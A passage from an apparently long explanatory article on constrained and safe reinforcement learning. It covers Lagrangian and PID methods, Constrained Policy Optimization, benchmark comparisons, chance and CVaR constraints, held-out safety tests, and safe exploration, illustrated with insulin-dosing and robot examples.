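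No failures in 200 trials is good evidence, but it is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 1.5%. The algorithm also had help from a second simulated patient, similar to the first, which it used to reduce the variance of its estimates. Without that help, it sometimes returned a harmful range, but still well under 5% of the time.

The larger limitation is that all 200 trials concern one virtual patient, whom Thomas and colleagues chose as representative. They argue that one patient is enough to show that ordinary methods can cause this harm and that a Seldonian algorithm can avoid it with a realistic amount of data. They call the work a proof of principle and say that neither algorithm is meant for direct clinical use. The number of months another patient would need depends on how much that patient's days vary, which can't be estimated from one patient's results.

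## Limiting average cost while the policy is trained

Most algorithms in safe reinforcement learning apply the limit on average cost during training. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) proposed this as the field's standard approach, and most researchers now use it.

Advocates of limiting average cost during training, like those of held-out tests, argue that a limit is easier to choose than a penalty weight. In a statement quoted by Packt Hub, OpenAI argued that with a constraint, "we pick outcomes, and let algorithms figure out the trade-offs". *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward for running in a circle and incurs a cost for leaving a safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot ran but ignored the zone, and with a weight of 5 it stayed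 safe but never learned to earn any reward. A designer would have to search between those values, and each guess would require a full training run.

Ray and colleagues add that safety requirements usually have a threshold below which reducing harm further makes no meaningful difference. A limit can express that threshold, but a penalty applies to every unit of cost, even below it. A separate cost function may also carry over between tasks, since a robot shouldn't hit people regardless of what it is building.

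Critics object that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behavior into the cost function, which someone still has to write. Ray and colleagues reply that cost functions, like reward functions, can be learned from human data. That helps with harms that are hard to write down, but not with harms that are missing from the data.

### Turning the limit into a price

The standard method combines reward and cost into one quantity, the Lagrangian:

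$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ enforces the limit as if an opponent chose it after seeing the policy, to make $\mathcal{L}$ as small as possible. If the policy is over the limit, the opponent can make $\mathcal{L}$ as negative as they like by raising $\lambda$. If the policy is within the limit, the best they can do is set $\lambda = 0$, which leaves $J_r(\pi)$. So the policy that does best against this opponent is the feasible policy with the highest reward, which is the solution to the original problem.

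The algorithm reverses the order and fixes $\lambda$ first. The term $\lambda d$ is then a constant, and maximizing $\mathcal{L}$ is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r(s,a) - \lambda c(s,a)$ at each step. This is a large part of the method's appeal, because any existing algorithm can do that job. Let $g(\lambda)$ be the highest value of $\mathcal{L}$ that any policy reaches at a given $\lambda$. It is never below the reward of the best feasible policy, since for that policy the subtracted term is zero or negative. The best choice of $\lambda$ is therefore the one that makes $g$ smallest. The slope of $g$ is $d - J_c(\pi_\lambda)$, where $\pi_\lambda$ is the best policy at that $\lambda$, so a step downhill is

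$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate. While cost exceeds the limit, $\lambda$ goes up, and while cost is below the limit, it goes down. Kushwaha and colleagues describe $\lambda$ as the price of cost. At $\lambda = 4$, another unit of cost is worth it only if it brings more than 4 units of reward.

Finding the best policy for every $\lambda$ would take too long, so in practice the algorithm runs some episodes, estimates the average cost, makes one small change to the policy and one to $\lambda$, and repeats. Such methods are called primal-dual. Safe RLHF, a method for fine-tuning language models, uses the same idea.

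### Why the cost oscillates

In a hypothetical example, an insulin policy's cost is its number of bad days per 100, and the limit is 10. Bolder dosing adds 4 units of reward for every extra bad day, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per bad day. Each update changes the number of bad days by $4 - \lambda$, then changes $\lambda$ by the new number of bad days minus 10, without letting it drop below zero. The right value of $\lambda$ is 4, because the penalty then exactly offsets the reward from an extra bad day. Training starts at 4 bad days with $\lambda = 0$.

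| Update | Bad days, standard rule | $\lambda$ | Bad days, with proportional term | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 14 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 7 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 10 | 4 |

Under the standard rule, $\lambda$ is a running total of past excess, so it keeps rising as long as cost is above the limit, even after cost has started to fall. At update 4 the policy is already improving, but $\lambda$ reaches 8, twice the correct value, which reduces the policy to 6 bad days. $\lambda$ then falls to zero and the cycle starts again. From update 2 on, the average is exactly 10 bad days, but half of the policies are over the limit. If training stops at update 3, it returns a policy with 14 bad days.

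Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized this as a familiar problem in control engineering. A controller that reacts only to the accumulated error, called an integral controller, tends to overshoot. If $x$ stands for the policy's parameters and $h(x)$ for the excess cost, training behaves roughly like a spring with friction:

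$$\ddot{x} + A\dot{x} + \alpha\, h(x)\nabla h(x) = 0.$$

The friction $A$ comes from the curvature of reward and cost. Both are linear in the example, so there is no friction and the oscillation never dies down. In problems with diminishing returns to risk, the oscillation usually dies down, but this can take many updates.

Their remedy is to compute the price from three terms:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\big).$$

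Here $\Delta$ is the current excess over the limit, $I$ is the accumulated excess (never below zero), and $\partial$ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if cost fell. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ weight the proportional, integral and derivative terms that give PID its name, and setting $K_P = K_D = 0$ gives the standard method. The last two columns of the table use $K_P = K_I = 1$ and $K_D = 0$. The proportional term raises the multiplier as soon as cost exceeds the limit and disappears as soon as cost returns to the limit, so the policy settles at 10 bad days by update 4. The derivative term can raise the multiplier while cost is still below the limit but climbing.

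Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or slow settling with the standard method in most of the simulated robot tasks they tried. Adding the proportional term removed most of this behavior. Raising $K_I$ alone also removed it, but then $\lambda$ jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. The benefit may depend on the setup, though. *Saute RL*, a 2022 paper on a different method, reports no significant difference between PID and the standard method, even after a lot of tuning.

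### When a single price is enough

All of this assumes that a suitable Lagrange multiplier exists. Whether it does depends on the curve of the best achievable reward against the cost limit. If the curve is concave, a straight line can touch it from above at any chosen limit, and the slope of that line is the multiplier at which the best policy for that limit also maximizes $\mathcal{L}$. If the curve had a dent, no multiplier would make the policies inside the dent optimal. Dents might seem likely, because reward and cost depend on the policy in complicated ways.

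Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the duality gap is zero, meaning that the smallest value of $g(\lambda)$ equals the reward of the best feasible policy. The theorem requires bounded rewards and costs, and at least one policy strictly within the limit (Slater's condition).

The proof describes each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of these frequencies. Blending the frequencies of two policies gives the frequencies of a third policy, a known result for Markov decision processes. So if one policy has 4 bad days in 100 and another has 20, there are policies at every rate in between with reward on or above the straight line between the two, which means the curve of best reward against cost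 has no dent.

The theorem covers all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting gap is at most proportional to the network's approximation error times $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.99$ that multiplier is 100. They also note that the networks people use often output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance, so they may not be flexible enough for the result to apply. Their convergence proof also assumes that the learning algorithm gets close to the best policy for each $\lambda$.

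Even the optimal multiplier $\lambda$ doesn't necessarily identify a safe policy. In the insulin example, at $\lambda = 4$ the extra reward from each bad day exactly equals the penalty for it, so a policy with 20 bad days has the same Lagrangian as one with 10. The algorithm must therefore also settle on a policy, or a mixture of policies, that meets the limit.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

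Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to avoid violations during training, not just at the end. Instead of adjusting $\lambda$ a little at a time, CPO calculates it from scratch at every update. It starts from an exact formula for how the expected cost changes between a current policy $\pi$ and a new one $\pi'$:

$$J_c(\pi') - J_c(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

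The cost advantage $A_c^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the extra future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of following $\pi$, and $\rho_{\pi'}$ describes which states the new policy visits. Nobody has run the new policy yet, so nobody knows $\rho_{\pi'}$. CPO uses the states that the current policy visits, which is a good approximation if the two policies are similar. It therefore solves

$$\max_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi,\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_r^{\pi}(s,a)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi,\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big] \le d, \quad \overline{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi) \le \eta,$$

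where $A_r^{\pi}$ is the same kind of advantage for reward. The last condition defines the trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the approximation to be reasonable. $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the action probabilities have moved, and $\eta$ is the step size. (The original paper calls it $\delta$, but it has nothing to do with a failure probability.) At $\eta = 0.01$, a policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability can shift to about 57% and 43%.

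For a large network this problem is still too hard, so CPO replaces the cost with a straight-line approximation. If $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $b$ for the gradient of the cost, the constraint becomes

$$J_c(\pi) - d + b^{T}(\theta' - \theta) \le 0.$$

In the insulin example, if the policy has 8 bad days and the limit is 10, CPO restricts the next update to at most 2 more. It carries over no penalty weight from earlier updates that could make it overshoot. Sampling and approximation errors can still push the policy over the limit. If the policy is so far over that no policy in the trust region would meet the approximate constraint, CPO makes an update aimed only at reducing cost.

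Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far a single update can exceed the limit:

$$J_c(\pi') \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\eta}\;\gamma\, M}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$M$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. With a discount of 0.99 and a step size of 0.01,

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times 0.99}{0.01^2} \approx 1{,}400,$$

so the expected cost can be as high as $d + 1{,}400\,M$. Suppose each step costs 0 or 1. The total discounted cost can then never be more than 100, whatever the policy does. With a limit of 10, the bound is weaker than this obvious maximum as soon as $M$ exceeds 0.064, meaning that in just one state the new policy's choice of action changes expected future cost by more than about a fifteenth of one harmful step. To bring the possible excess down to 1 with $M = 1$, the step size would have to be about two million times smaller. The experiments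 in the CPO paper used a discount of 0.995, for which the multiplier is about 5,600, and limits between 0.1 and 10.

The bound also assumes that CPO knows the true cost and advantages. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends the analysis to a related method, notes that neither its own bounds nor CPO's account for the error from estimating these quantities from episodes. Achiam and colleagues derived a stricter update that would keep every policy feasible if the first policy was feasible and the estimates were exact, but its steps are so small at discounts near 1 that they replaced it with the trust region. The bound supports keeping updates small, but it can't certify a policy.

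In their experiments with simulated robots that ran in circles or gathered objects, CPO nevertheless kept cost close to the limit throughout training, while a primal-dual method often overshot or overcorrected. Under the primal-dual method, one four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, around update 350. Its cost then rose faster than $\lambda$ could adjust. Starting with a very high $\lambda$ prevented violations in the simplest tasks but could greatly reduce reward.

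### Safety Gym and its successors

A larger comparison two years later reversed that ranking. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. Ray and colleagues tested algorithms on 18 of these tasks, with three training runs per task. Each episode had 1,000 steps, each unsafe step added 1 to the episode's cost, and the limit on the average cost per episode was 25.

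The baseline was PPO, a standard algorithm that ignored the cost. Averaged over the tasks, CPO's cost above the limit was 59% of PPO's. For the Lagrangian versions of PPO and of TRPO, another standard algorithm, it was only 2.6% and 1.8% of PPO's. Limiting the cost this closely reduced their reward to 24% and 33% of PPO's, while CPO earned 78%. On the tasks with a four-legged robot, the Lagrangian methods earned almost no reward, and CPO violated the limit slightly more than PPO did.

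Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors in CPO and suggested that the new tasks were harder than the old ones. They had also left out a safety margin used in most of the 2017 experiments, which added extra cost to states from which a learned model predicted danger. Results also depend on the implementation. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the successor to Safety Gym, compared three code bases for CPO and found ratios of average reward to average cost ranging from 0.17 to 0.56. The 2019 results are therefore good evidence that CPO's theory doesn't ensure it meets cost limits in practice, but weaker evidence that Lagrangian methods are better in general.

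The test setup has changed little since. *SGPC* (2026) and *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026), both from November, still use a default limit of 25. The goals of *CSPO* (2026) still include fewer oscillations and faster recovery from violations.

The broadest recent comparison comes from Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, who built a much faster simulator and ran seven safety methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They trained each method ten times per task for 500 million steps and measured the final policy over 128 episodes. A method counted as safe on a task if its average cost was below 25. These are the results for some of the methods:

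| Method | How it handles cost | Safe on | Best safe reward on |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 12% of tasks | 2 of 24 |
| PPOCost | subtracts it from the reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | learns a price | 96% | 2 |
| PPO-PID | learns a price with the PID rule | 79% | 1 |
| FOCOPS | limits cost within a trust region | 83% | 6 |
| P3O | raises a penalty after violations | 71% | 8 |

PPO-Lagrangian was the most reliable method but earned one of the lowest rewards, much as in 2019. PID was less cautious. This doesn't contradict Stooke and colleagues, who mainly measured violations during training, while this table covers only the final policies. The rankings are fragile. Changing one general PPO setting, unrelated to safety, raised the reward of three of the methods on a box-pushing task from about 30 to 81 and put them ahead of FOCOPS. With three training runs, the number used in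 2019, the margin of error on a final score was typically about 40% of the score.

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) also reports that PPO-Lagrangian policies exceeded the cost limit in 20.8% of 1,200 test episodes on a simulated driving task, and exceeded four times the limit in 13.2%.

### Adding a failure probability

None of these methods provides a failure probability $\delta$ for the policy it returns. The algorithm estimates cost from a sample of episodes and adjusts the policy until the estimate is near the limit, but the estimate can be too low. Repeating the training gives only a rough idea of how often the returned policy exceeds the limit. Even if all ten runs of a method returned feasible policies, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

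The user can get a $\delta$ by freezing the finished policy and applying a held-out safety test to it. If the user can run the policy on new episodes, the test doesn't need importance sampling.

A simulator can quickly run enough episodes for this test. An episode's cost in Safety Gym can range from 0 to 1,000, so with 128 test episodes Hoeffding's bound is 108 above the observed average, and no policy could pass at a limit of 25. About 60,000 episodes would reduce the margin to 5. That is 60 million steps, which would take about a minute at the million steps per second that Tomilin and colleagues reached on their fastest tasks. The certificate would apply only to the simulator, not to a real robot.

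Data from real patients are scarce, and a policy trained right up to its limit will usually fail the held-out test. In the clinic's test, with 400 held-out days and the exact binomial bound, a policy right at the limit of 10% bad days has a 3.6% chance of passing. That chance rises to about a third at 8% bad days and about 87% at 6%. Anyone who plans to test a policy should therefore train it toward a stricter limit than the test's and accept less reward.

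## Limiting the probability of a bad episode and the size of the worst outcomes

A limit on average cost can't distinguish between policies with the same average, even if they harm people in very different ways. Suppose a monitor reads a patient's blood sugar every five minutes, 288 times a day, and each dangerously low reading adds 1 to the cost. Under policy A, every day has exactly one low reading. Under policy B, one day in 100 has 100 low readings in a row, more than eight hours of hypoglycemia, and the other days have none. Both policies average one low reading a day, so a limit on the average either accepts both or rejects both.

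Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023, *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*) object that such a limit permits violations in every episode as long as the total is small enough, even though one collision is unacceptable for a self-driving car. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*) argue the same about Mars rovers, where one violation may be catastrophic and engineers want more than safety "on average".

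### Three alternatives to the average

A chance constraint puts a limit on the violation probability. Like Paternain and colleagues, Chen and colleagues require the agent to stay in a safe set of states $S_{\text{safe}}$ for the whole episode:

$$\Pr\big(s_t \in S_{\text{safe}} \ \text{ for every } t\big) \ge 1-\epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$, this constraint accepts policy B, whose violation probability is 0.01, and rejects policy A, which has a low reading every day. Most patients would probably prefer policy A. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) uses a more flexible version, in which an episode counts as bad only when its total cost reaches a threshold. If a bad day is one with at least four low readings, policy A passes, but policy B still passes too, because a chance constraint does not measure how bad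 the bad episodes are.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does. It is the average cost of the worst fraction $q$ of episodes. For $q = 0.05$, the worst five days in 100 under policy B are the day with 100 low readings and four days with none, so the CVaR is 20. Chow and colleagues use the formula

$$\text{CVaR}_q = \min_{\nu}\left\{\nu + \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C(\tau)-\nu)^+\big]\right\},$$

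where $C(\tau)$ is the total cost of an episode and $(x)^+$ is $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The best $\nu$ is the value at risk, the cost that separates the worst fraction $q$ of episodes from the rest. CVaR is never smaller than the value at risk, so a policy with a CVaR of at most $d$ also has a probability of at most $q$ of costing more than $d$. (Chow and colleagues label the level by $1-q$, so their 0.95 means the worst 5%.)

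An almost-sure constraint, $\Pr(C(\tau) \le d) = 1$, is stricter than a constraint on either the probability of a bad episode or the size of the worst outcomes at the same $d$. With a limit of three low readings a day, policy A satisfies it and policy B does not.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average low readings per day | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of a day with any low reading | 1 | 0.01 |
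| CVaR of the worst 5% of days | 1 | 20 |
| Most low readings in a day | 1 | 100 |

An agent can meet an almost-sure limit on its total cost by tracking how much of the limit remains. Wachi and colleagues, in their survey of constraint formulations, define a remaining budget that starts at $d$ and falls by the cost of each step. Because costs are never negative, the total stays within $d$ exactly when no step costs more than the remaining budget. This turns a limit on the whole episode into a limit on each step, which is easier to enforce.

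The agent still has to predict an action's cost before taking it. MASE, the 2023 algorithm by Wachi and colleagues, estimates each action's cost with an error margin that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. It takes only actions whose estimate plus margin fits the current limit. If no action qualifies, it triggers an emergency stop that resets the environment, and it penalizes the action that led there. MASE therefore guarantees safety with probability at least $1-\delta$, rather than the probability 1 in the definition, and it needs an emergency stop that always works. That assumption is reasonable for many machines but not for insulin dosing, because an injected dose can't be withdrawn.

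### Training against rare events

The Lagrangian method for average cost also works for chance constraints and CVaR, with the probability of a bad episode or the CVaR replacing the average. The difficulty is estimating how a change in the policy affects rare outcomes.

At each update, Chow and colleagues' algorithm for CVaR runs a batch of episodes and adjusts three things:

- It raises $\nu$ if more than a fraction $q$ of the episodes cost at least $\nu$, and lowers it if fewer do, so that $\nu$ settles at the value at risk.
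- It shifts the policy toward better performance and away from costly episodes. Only episodes that cost more than $\nu$ count as costly, each in proportion to the excess.
- It adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ as for average cost, but using the estimated CVaR.

The step size for $\nu$ shrinks most slowly, the policy's shrinks faster, and the one for $\lambda$ shrinks fastest. As a result, $\nu$ nearly settles before the policy changes much, and the policy nearly settles before $\lambda$ changes much. Chow and colleagues prove that the policy converges to a local optimum. A chance constraint has no $\nu$ to estimate, and every episode over the threshold counts equally, however far over it is.

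At $q = 0.05$, 19 out of 20 episodes contain no information about how to reduce the tail. In a test problem about when to buy goods whose price keeps doubling or halving, Chow and colleagues set the number of sampled episodes at 500,000, of which only about 25,000 would fall in the tail. Sampling that many episodes is practical only in simulation.

For a chance constraint on states, Chen and colleagues use the gradient

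$$\nabla_\theta \Pr(\text{episode safe}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[G \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $G$ is 1 if the whole episode was safe and 0 otherwise. The update makes the actions of safe episodes more likely. An episode with 900 safe steps followed by one unsafe step contributes nothing, and early in training most episodes may be like that. Their improved version replaces $G$ at each step with the product of two numbers: 1 or 0 for whether the agent has been safe so far, and an estimate of the probability that it will stay safe until the end. The 900 safe steps then count.

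The multiplier $\lambda$ rises after an unsafe episode and falls after a safe one. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the upward step is 19 times as large as the downward step, so the two balance when one episode in 20 is unsafe. Chen and colleagues prove that, if each policy update gets close to the best policy for the current $\lambda$, the violation probability averaged over all the policies in training ends up at $\epsilon$ or below. As with average cost, this does not guarantee that the last policy meets the limit.

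The method was tested on a simulated lunar lander that had to keep its speed below 0.9 for the entire descent, with a target of 95% safe landings. Averaged over ten training runs, an unconstrained agent was safe in 84.3% of landings, and an agent with a cumulative constraint in 89.0%. The first version of the chance-constraint gradient gave 93.3%. The improved version gave 95.3%, the only result to reach the target, and earned nearly as much reward as the unconstrained agent.

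In their navigation task, they tried many penalty weights for both kinds of constraint, and the chance-constrained policies generally earned more reward at the same share of safe episodes. This result better answers the objection that the cumulative constraint was simply too loose.

### From unsafe steps to unsafe episodes

Researchers who want a chance constraint often train with a cumulative one anyway, since a low enough cumulative limit implies it. Let $U_t$ be 1 if step $t$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so

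$$\Pr(\text{at least one unsafe step}) \;\le\; \sum_t \Pr(U_t = 1) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t U_t\Big].$$

If the expected number of unsafe steps per episode is at most $\epsilon$, the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step is also at most $\epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 0.05$, this allows an average of one unsafe step in 20 episodes. The usual limit in Safety Gym is an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode, which a policy can meet even if every episode is unsafe.

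A policy can meet the chance constraint and still violate the cumulative one, because one bad episode can contain many unsafe steps. Suppose 4% of episodes have 50 unsafe steps each and the rest have none. The violation probability is 4%, which meets a 5% chance constraint. But the expected number of unsafe steps per episode is $0.04 \times 50 = 2$, forty times the cumulative limit of 0.05. To meet that limit, the policy would have to reduce bad episodes to 0.1% of all episodes, so the cumulative constraint is in effect fifty times as strict as the chance constraint it replaces.

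The expected number of unsafe steps equals the violation probability times the average number of unsafe steps in a bad episode. The two constraints therefore coincide only when a bad episode never has more than one unsafe step. A designer can get the same effect by setting the cost to 1 for the first unsafe step of an episode and 0 for later ones, and adding a record of past violations to the state. The expected cost then equals the violation probability. However, after the first violation, this cost no longer discourages the agent from causing further harm in that episode.

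The ordinary cumulative version's extra strictness reduces reward. Chen and colleagues prove that its best policy earns at most about $\lambda\epsilon$ less than the best policy under the chance constraint, where $\lambda$ is the cumulative version's optimal multiplier when cost is the share of steps that are unsafe. At $\epsilon = 0$ the two versions are the same, since both require every step to be safe. For small $\epsilon$ the loss may still be substantial, because $\lambda$ depends on $\epsilon$ and is large when the constraint is hard to satisfy. The duality gap of the chance constraint is also at most $\lambda\epsilon$. This gap is zero for average cost, but Chen and colleagues do not show that it is zero for the chance constraint.

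### A humanoid and a drone

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed a theory of training under chance constraints and tried the algorithm on real robots. Let $V(\theta)$ be the violation probability minus $\epsilon$, so that a positive value means the policy is over the limit. At each update, the algorithm looks for the direction $\xi$ that is closest to the steepest increase in reward among those that satisfy

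$$a\,V(\theta) + \nabla V(\theta)^{T}\xi + \frac{b}{2}\|\xi\|^2 \le 0,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants, and it moves the policy a distance $h$ times $\xi$. If the estimates are exact and $h$ is small enough, the new value of $V$ is at most $(1-ah)$ times the old one. Take $ah = 0.1$ and a limit of 5%. A policy with a violation probability of 3% can then rise to at most 3.2% in the next update, and a policy at 9% must come down to 8.6% or less. No multiplier carries over from earlier updates.

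Real estimates come from a finite number of episodes and may be biased. Mestres and colleagues prove that if the first policy is feasible, then with high probability the whole run of policies stays within a margin of the limit, and that the margin shrinks as the bias falls and the number of episodes grows. Training toward a limit lowered by that margin would make every policy feasible. But the theorem requires about 200,000 episodes per update to estimate the violation probability to within one percentage point (apart from bias) at each of 1,000 updates, with a 5% failure probability for the whole run. Estimating the gradient takes even more episodes, and that number grows with the size of the network. Mestres and colleagues say that their experiments do not meet this requirement.

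Nor did they train the robots on the chance constraint itself. A single safe-or-unsafe signal per episode tended to stall learning, so they used a smoothed cumulative cost. The union bound would justify this if they had counted all steps equally, but they discounted later ones because it worked better. For an episode of $T$ steps and a discount $\gamma$, their analysis gives

$$\Pr(\text{at least one unsafe step}) \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{-t}.$$

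The humanoid's episodes lasted 10 seconds with 50 decisions per second, so $T = 500$. For $\epsilon = 0.05$, the bound is 6.5% at a discount of 0.999. At 0.99, an unsafe step at the end of the episode counts for less than a hundredth of one at the start, so the bound rises to 150%, which guarantees nothing. A stricter limit can lower the bound to a useful level, but it makes the policy more cautious.

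The humanoid, a Unitree G1, learned to walk, squat and crawl under limits on its posture. In the squatting task, it had to keep its base at least 0.4 meters above the ground. In simulation, the new algorithm violated this limit less often than CPO or PPO-Lagrangian, and its reward was higher than CPO's and about the same as PPO-Lagrangian's. Plain PPO with a well-chosen penalty did about as well, but the right penalty weight varied a lot from task to task. The policies then ran on the physical robots without further training, and a small drone avoided obstacles that flew toward it. These results are evidence that the algorithm trains useful and fairly safe policies, but they do not measure the risk that the physical robots pose.

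### Bounding the violation probability from sampled episodes

One way to get such a number is to run the finished policy many times. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, run it for $N = 1{,}000$ episodes, count the $k$ episodes that break the safety constraint, and fit a boundary around the states from which the policy appears to be safe. If the boundary has $m$ adjustable parameters, their theorem, which comes from control engineering, gives an upper bound on the violation probability. The bound is the smallest $\epsilon$ for which

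$$\binom{k+m-1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k+m-1}\binom{N}{i}\,\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N-i} \le \delta.$$

With $m = 1$, this is the exact binomial bound from the clinic example. At $\delta = 0.001$, the level they use, 1,000 episodes with no violations give a bound of 0.7%, and 1,000 episodes with 50 violations give 7.5%. Extra parameters let the boundary fit chance features of the sample, so the bound must be looser. With $m = 10$, the same 50 violations give about 13%. A user who only wants to know the violation probability should therefore count violations without fitting any parameters.

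The boundary is still useful for further training. Prashant and Easwaran fit a strict boundary and a lenient one, then start new training episodes from initial states that tend to lead into the region between them. They report a lower and an upper bound on the violation probability before and after this second phase. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the range narrowed from 11–41% to 9–18%. On CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole, it narrowed from 21–48% to 10–15%. When they continued the original training instead, the upper bound ended at 45% on Ant and 43% on CartPole.

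The improvement is large, but these percentages come from a shortcut formula whose results can be too low. With 50 violations and ten parameters, the formula gives 8.8%, while the theorem gives 13%. With no violations and one parameter, the formula gives 0%, which no finite number of episodes can establish.

### One test for averages and tails

A held-out safety test can certify an average, a violation probability or a CVaR, depending on how the user defines $g$. In the clinic example, the cost was 1 for a bad day and 0 for any other, so the average cost was also the violation probability and the test certified both.

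For CVaR, the algorithm first uses the candidate data to pick a value of $\nu$, then scores each episode in the safety data as $\nu + (C(\tau)-\nu)^+/q$. CVaR is the minimum expected score over all values of $\nu$, so an upper bound on the expected score at any fixed $\nu$ is also an upper bound on CVaR. A badly chosen $\nu$ makes the test harder to pass but doesn't invalidate it.

The choice between averages and tails determines what to measure, and it is thus separate from the choice of whether to check during training or in a held-out test. For example, a designer can train with an average cost, because it is easy to optimize, and then test the violation probability. Almost-sure constraints are an exception because a test can't confirm them. The true violation probability might still be slightly above zero however many episodes go well, so a claim of probability 1 has to rest on knowledge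 of how the system works.

Estimating CVaR takes more test data than estimating an average because the estimate depends almost entirely on the worst episodes. Of 400 held-out days, only about 20 belong to the worst 5%. Dividing by $q = 0.05$ can also stretch the range of the scores by a factor of 20. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the number of episodes needed grows with the square of the range, so the same margin of error can take 400 times as many episodes.

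A chance constraint avoids a wide range of scores because each episode scores either 0 or 1. With 128 test episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, a policy passes a 5% limit under the exact binomial bound if at most two episodes are unsafe. A smaller limit $\epsilon$ requires more episodes. Passing a 0.1% limit takes about 3,000 episodes, none of them unsafe.

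## Keeping every policy tried during training within the limit

A held-out test can protect only the people exposed to the policy after the test. An agent that learns on patients, or on a robot working among people, may have done much of its harm by then. Suppose an insulin agent tries 60 settings on a patient for one day each, and half of them carry a 30% chance of causing dangerously low blood sugar that day. The patient can expect nine such episodes before the test begins.

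A second argument for safety during training is that finding a much better policy eventually requires trying something new. Logged records contain a lot of information about policies close to the baseline but very little about the rest, because importance weights become so uneven. Simulators help, but *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) points out that real environments rarely match them exactly and also change over time. In medicine and robotics, there may also be no harmless trial period. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) stresses that in such applications the safety requirement holds from the first trial, so nobody can adjust the algorithm by trial and error beforehand.

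Most algorithms that guarantee safety throughout training repeat the same loop:

1. Start from a policy known to be within the limit.
2. Use the data so far to work out which environments are still plausible. This confidence set must contain the true environment in every round, with probability at least $1-\delta$ for the whole run.
3. Run only policies whose cost is within the limit in every plausible environment.
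4. Add the new data, which rule out some environments, so that more policies qualify.

If the true environment stays in the confidence set throughout training, every policy the agent runs is feasible. Because this guarantee depends on a single event, one $\delta$ covers hundreds of policies without being divided among them.

### How the safe set grows

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015, applies this loop to a few adjustable numbers, such as CR and CF in the insulin formula. The unknown part of the environment is the function $J_c(x)$, the expected cost at each setting $x$. (The original version keeps a performance score above a threshold, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.)

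SafeOpt models this function with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate $\mu_t(x)$ for every setting and an uncertainty $\sigma_t(x)$, which is small near settings already tried. The upper bound on the cost is $u_t(x) = \mu_t(x) + \beta_t\sigma_t(x)$, where $\beta_t$ controls how cautious the bound is. SafeOpt also needs a Lipschitz constant $L$, the steepest slope that the cost function can have. The new safe set is

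$$S_t = \big\{x' : u_t(x) + L\,\|x-x'\| \le d \ \text{ for some } x \in S_{t-1}\big\}.$$

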